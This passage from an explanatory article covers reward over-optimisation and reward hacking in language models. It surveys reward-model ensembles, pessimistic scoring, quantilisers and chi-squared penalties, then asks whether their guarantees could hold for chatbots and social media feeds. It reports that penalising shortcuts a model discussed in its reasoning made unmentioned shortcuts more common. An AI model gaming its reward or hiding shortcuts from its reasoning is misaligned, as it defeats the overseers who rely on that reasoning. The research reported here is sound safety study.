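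In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' set-up with ensembles of reward models, and found that pessimistic scoring practically eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, it reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. But the experiment again used a larger reward model in place of human raters, so it left out the errors that real raters share. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the models sometimes made similar mistakes. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in their final training. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that models and their evaluators often develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other.

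In 2025 Audrey Huang and colleagues gave pessimism a firmer theoretical basis. They proved that best-of-N eventually fails as N grows, and used the chi-squared divergence to design a way of selecting answers that doesn't get worse with more candidates. Their guarantee depends on the reward model's average squared error on the base policy's answers, so it still requires some knowledge of true utility.

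Penalising the bad behaviour developers can see gives no comparable guarantee. Google reported in October 2026 that when a training run penalised shortcuts a model discussed openly in its reasoning, shortcuts it didn't mention became more common.

### Could a chatbot or feed meet the conditions?

Every guarantee requires some knowledge of true utility, but some require much less than others:

| Method | What developers must know | Chatbot | Feed |
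|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | How much harm the base policy does on average | Possible for checkable claims and single answers | Possible for a fixed set of posts |
| Early stopping | The largest possible angle between proxy and true utility | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Chi-squared penalty | The correlation under the base policy | Roughly, from a checked sample | Only for goals that users can report |
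| Lowest score in an ensemble | That one model never overrates an answer | No | No |

For a chatbot, the quantiliser's condition is the most realistic. Experts could check a random sample of the base policy's answers. If they found no dangerous falsehood in 3,000 answers, the developers could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about one in 1,000. Sampling from the top 10 per cent could raise that rate at most tenfold, to below about one in 100. To lower this limit to one in 10,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 300,000 checked answers without a dangerous falsehood. That would be very expensive, and the result would apply only to questions similar to those in the sample.

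This guarantee is also more useful for rare, serious errors than for common ones. If a fifth of the base policy's answers contain some mistake, a tenfold limit allows every answer from the optimised policy to contain it. Developers would have to make the base policy more accurate before the bound could limit that mistake.

A modest sample is usually enough to estimate a correlation, which makes the chi-squared condition look easier to meet, but the sample can miss the answers that make a proxy dangerous. In the three-answer example, there is a 13 per cent chance that 100 sampled answers won't include the bad one. The proxy and acceptability would then appear perfectly correlated, and the formula would give a penalty of zero.

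For early stopping, a developer would need to estimate how often a chatbot produces each possible piece of text, which Karwowski and colleagues say can be resource-intensive and noisy even in simpler settings. They suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements, but that wouldn't guarantee an upper limit on it. In practice, developers can stop when a trusted score begins to fall, but they have no guarantee about what that score fails to measure.

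Counting alone limits how much a feed's ranking can increase the share of false posts. If a platform collects 1,500 candidate posts and a user reads 150 of them, no ranking can make false posts more than ten times as common in what the user reads as among the candidates. In Li and Gao's data, 0.8 per cent of election posts linked to unreliable sources. If the candidates contained the same share, the worst possible ranking would raise it to 8 per cent of what the user reads. The bound is very loose, since posts linking to unreliable sources got fewer views on average than posts linking to credible ones.

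It also assumes the candidates stay the same, although publishers may adapt what they write to the ranking. Earlier rankings also affect which accounts people follow and which posts they share, and so which posts become candidates. The platform would have to keep measuring how many candidate posts are false, but most posts contain claims nobody has checked.
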